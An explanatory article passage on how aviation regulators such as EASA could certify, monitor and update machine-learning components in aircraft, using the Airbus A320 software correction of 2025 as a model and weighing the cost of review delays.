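Even when a network's weights are fixed, the conditions around it change in service. An airport may install new lights, or a camera lens may slowly become scratched. When the inputs move away from the training data, engineers call it drift. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace.

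A problem at one airport can go unnoticed in figures for the whole fleet. Suppose a fleet makes 2 million landings a year, and its runway detector disagrees with an independent position check on one landing in 1,000, or about 38 times a week. If one airport then changes its lights and the detector starts to fail on a tenth of the 20 landings there each day, the fleet's weekly total rises to about 52, which could be mistaken for an unusually bad week. At that airport, disagreements rise from one every seven weeks to 14 a week. The operator should therefore track results by airport, weather and software version as well as for the whole fleet.

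Without a crew, the operator would also lose pilots' reports of odd behaviour that no indicator covers. Today a pilot can report that the autopilot "felt wrong" on an approach that ended safely. A pilotless aircraft would need to record far more data, and someone would need to review flights where nothing obviously failed.

While there are still pilots, the data depend partly on their cooperation. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that companies should use pilots' data only with their collective consent, never to punish them, and only within the scope of the system originally certified. Taken literally, the last condition could prevent a manufacturer from using data from a dangerous landing approach to train the next version of the system. Pilots have good reason to fear punishment, and it would also discourage honest reports. An agreement could protect them from punishment and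 still allow the system to be retrained for safety.

Manufacturers must already report possible unsafe conditions to the authorities, in Europe within 72 hours of identifying them. The authority can then order a correction, restrict operations or ground the fleet. With a learned component, the first step might be to shrink the operational design domain, for example by banning landings on snow. Authorities and applicants should agree before entry into service on which results would trigger a restriction, because agreement is much harder once hundreds of aircraft are earning money. The authority can safely restrict or suspend an AI controller only if the provider has a working fallback.

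### How Airbus corrected 6,000 aircraft

The Airbus A320 action of November 2025 shows how this works for conventional software. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus blamed solar radiation, which had probably corrupted data in the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons.

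On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act, and EASA issued an emergency directive requiring the fix before each aircraft's next passenger flight. On most of the roughly 6,000 aircraft, mechanics reloaded an earlier software version, which took a few hours. Some older aircraft needed different hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix.

This was possible because the crew survived and the aircraft's recorders kept the data. Airbus also knew which version each aircraft carried, had an earlier version it trusted, and could reach every operator. EASA could legally make the correction compulsory. An applicant seeking approval for a learned component needs all of these conditions.

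However, 29 days passed between the event and the directive. If each of the 6,000 aircraft flew eight hours a day, together they flew about 1.4 million hours with the vulnerable computer in that time. No average performance figure would have revealed a fault this rare. The investigation started from a single event, and engineers had to work out its cause.

When a neural network makes an error in service, investigators might not find out which other inputs cause the same error, so they would not know whether to restrict one airport or ground the fleet. Going back to an earlier version isn't always safe either. If the developers retrained the network because airports had installed new lights, the old version would still misread them. The manufacturer should therefore keep testing the previous version against current conditions, so that it knows in advance whether that version is still usable.

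### What a retrained model must prove again

EASA's proposal would allow learning only offline, with each new version introduced through a controlled and documented change. The list of hazards and the safety targets can carry over if the function and its domain stay the same. The approval of an independent monitor can also carry over if the monitor can protect the aircraft from anything the new network might do. The developers have to repeat the checks on any new data, the tests on unseen examples, the comparison between the trained and installed versions, and any formal proofs about the weights, and they have to run new closed-loop simulations.

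Supervisors also need attention when the system is updated. A supervisor who has learned that the old version struggled with low sun may watch for the wrong weakness in the new one. If the airline has updated only half its fleet, the same supervisor may have to deal with both versions on one shift.

A manufacturer could install the update on a few aircraft first. If 20 aircraft each make 2,000 landings a year, a month of flying gives about 3,300 landings. A month without a dangerous error would put the rate of such errors below about one in 1,100 landings. The trial would catch a gross mistake before the update reached the other 980 aircraft, but the case against rarer failures would still rest on the monitor, the simulations and the other evidence.

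### Who is able to check the evidence

Authorities depend on manufacturers for much of their technical knowledge. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the training company CAE as members of the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07. Authorities need people who build machine learning to help write the rules for it, but the same companies may later apply under those rules, and they have an interest in tests they already know how to pass. The approval of the 737 MAX is a warning, because the FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own staff.

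In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities consider what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts require independent assessment. It also recommends early, non-binding technical talks to avoid surprises late in a project. These talks help inexperienced regulators, but they also let the applicant define the problem before anyone else has studied it.

One useful safeguard would be a test set that the regulator or an independent laboratory collects and the applicant never sees. The regulator could then find out, for example, that a network misses runways in snow, without matching the manufacturer's expertise in training networks. The set would lose its value if the applicant could keep resubmitting versions until one passed, so whoever runs the test would have to replace the examples or limit the number of attempts.

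Manufacturers can reply that excessive demands also lead to deaths. EASA accepts that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. If a new warning system would prevent one fatal accident every four years, delaying it two years for extra review would allow half an accident on average. If the review has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause two accidents before the authority grounded the fleet, it would prevent only 0.2 accidents on average, so the delay does more harm than good. If the flaw would cause ten accidents before anyone understood it, the review would prevent one on average, so the delay is justified.

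That second number depends on how quickly someone can detect and correct a fault in service, so good monitoring supports a shorter review. It also depends on what happens when the system fails. A new warning in a two-pilot cockpit can fail silently and leave the crew about as safe as before, as long as they haven't come to rely on it. A system that replaces one of the pilots removes someone who might have noticed the failure. The harm caused by delay is therefore a good reason to approve the warning sooner, but a much weaker reason to remove the pilot sooner.
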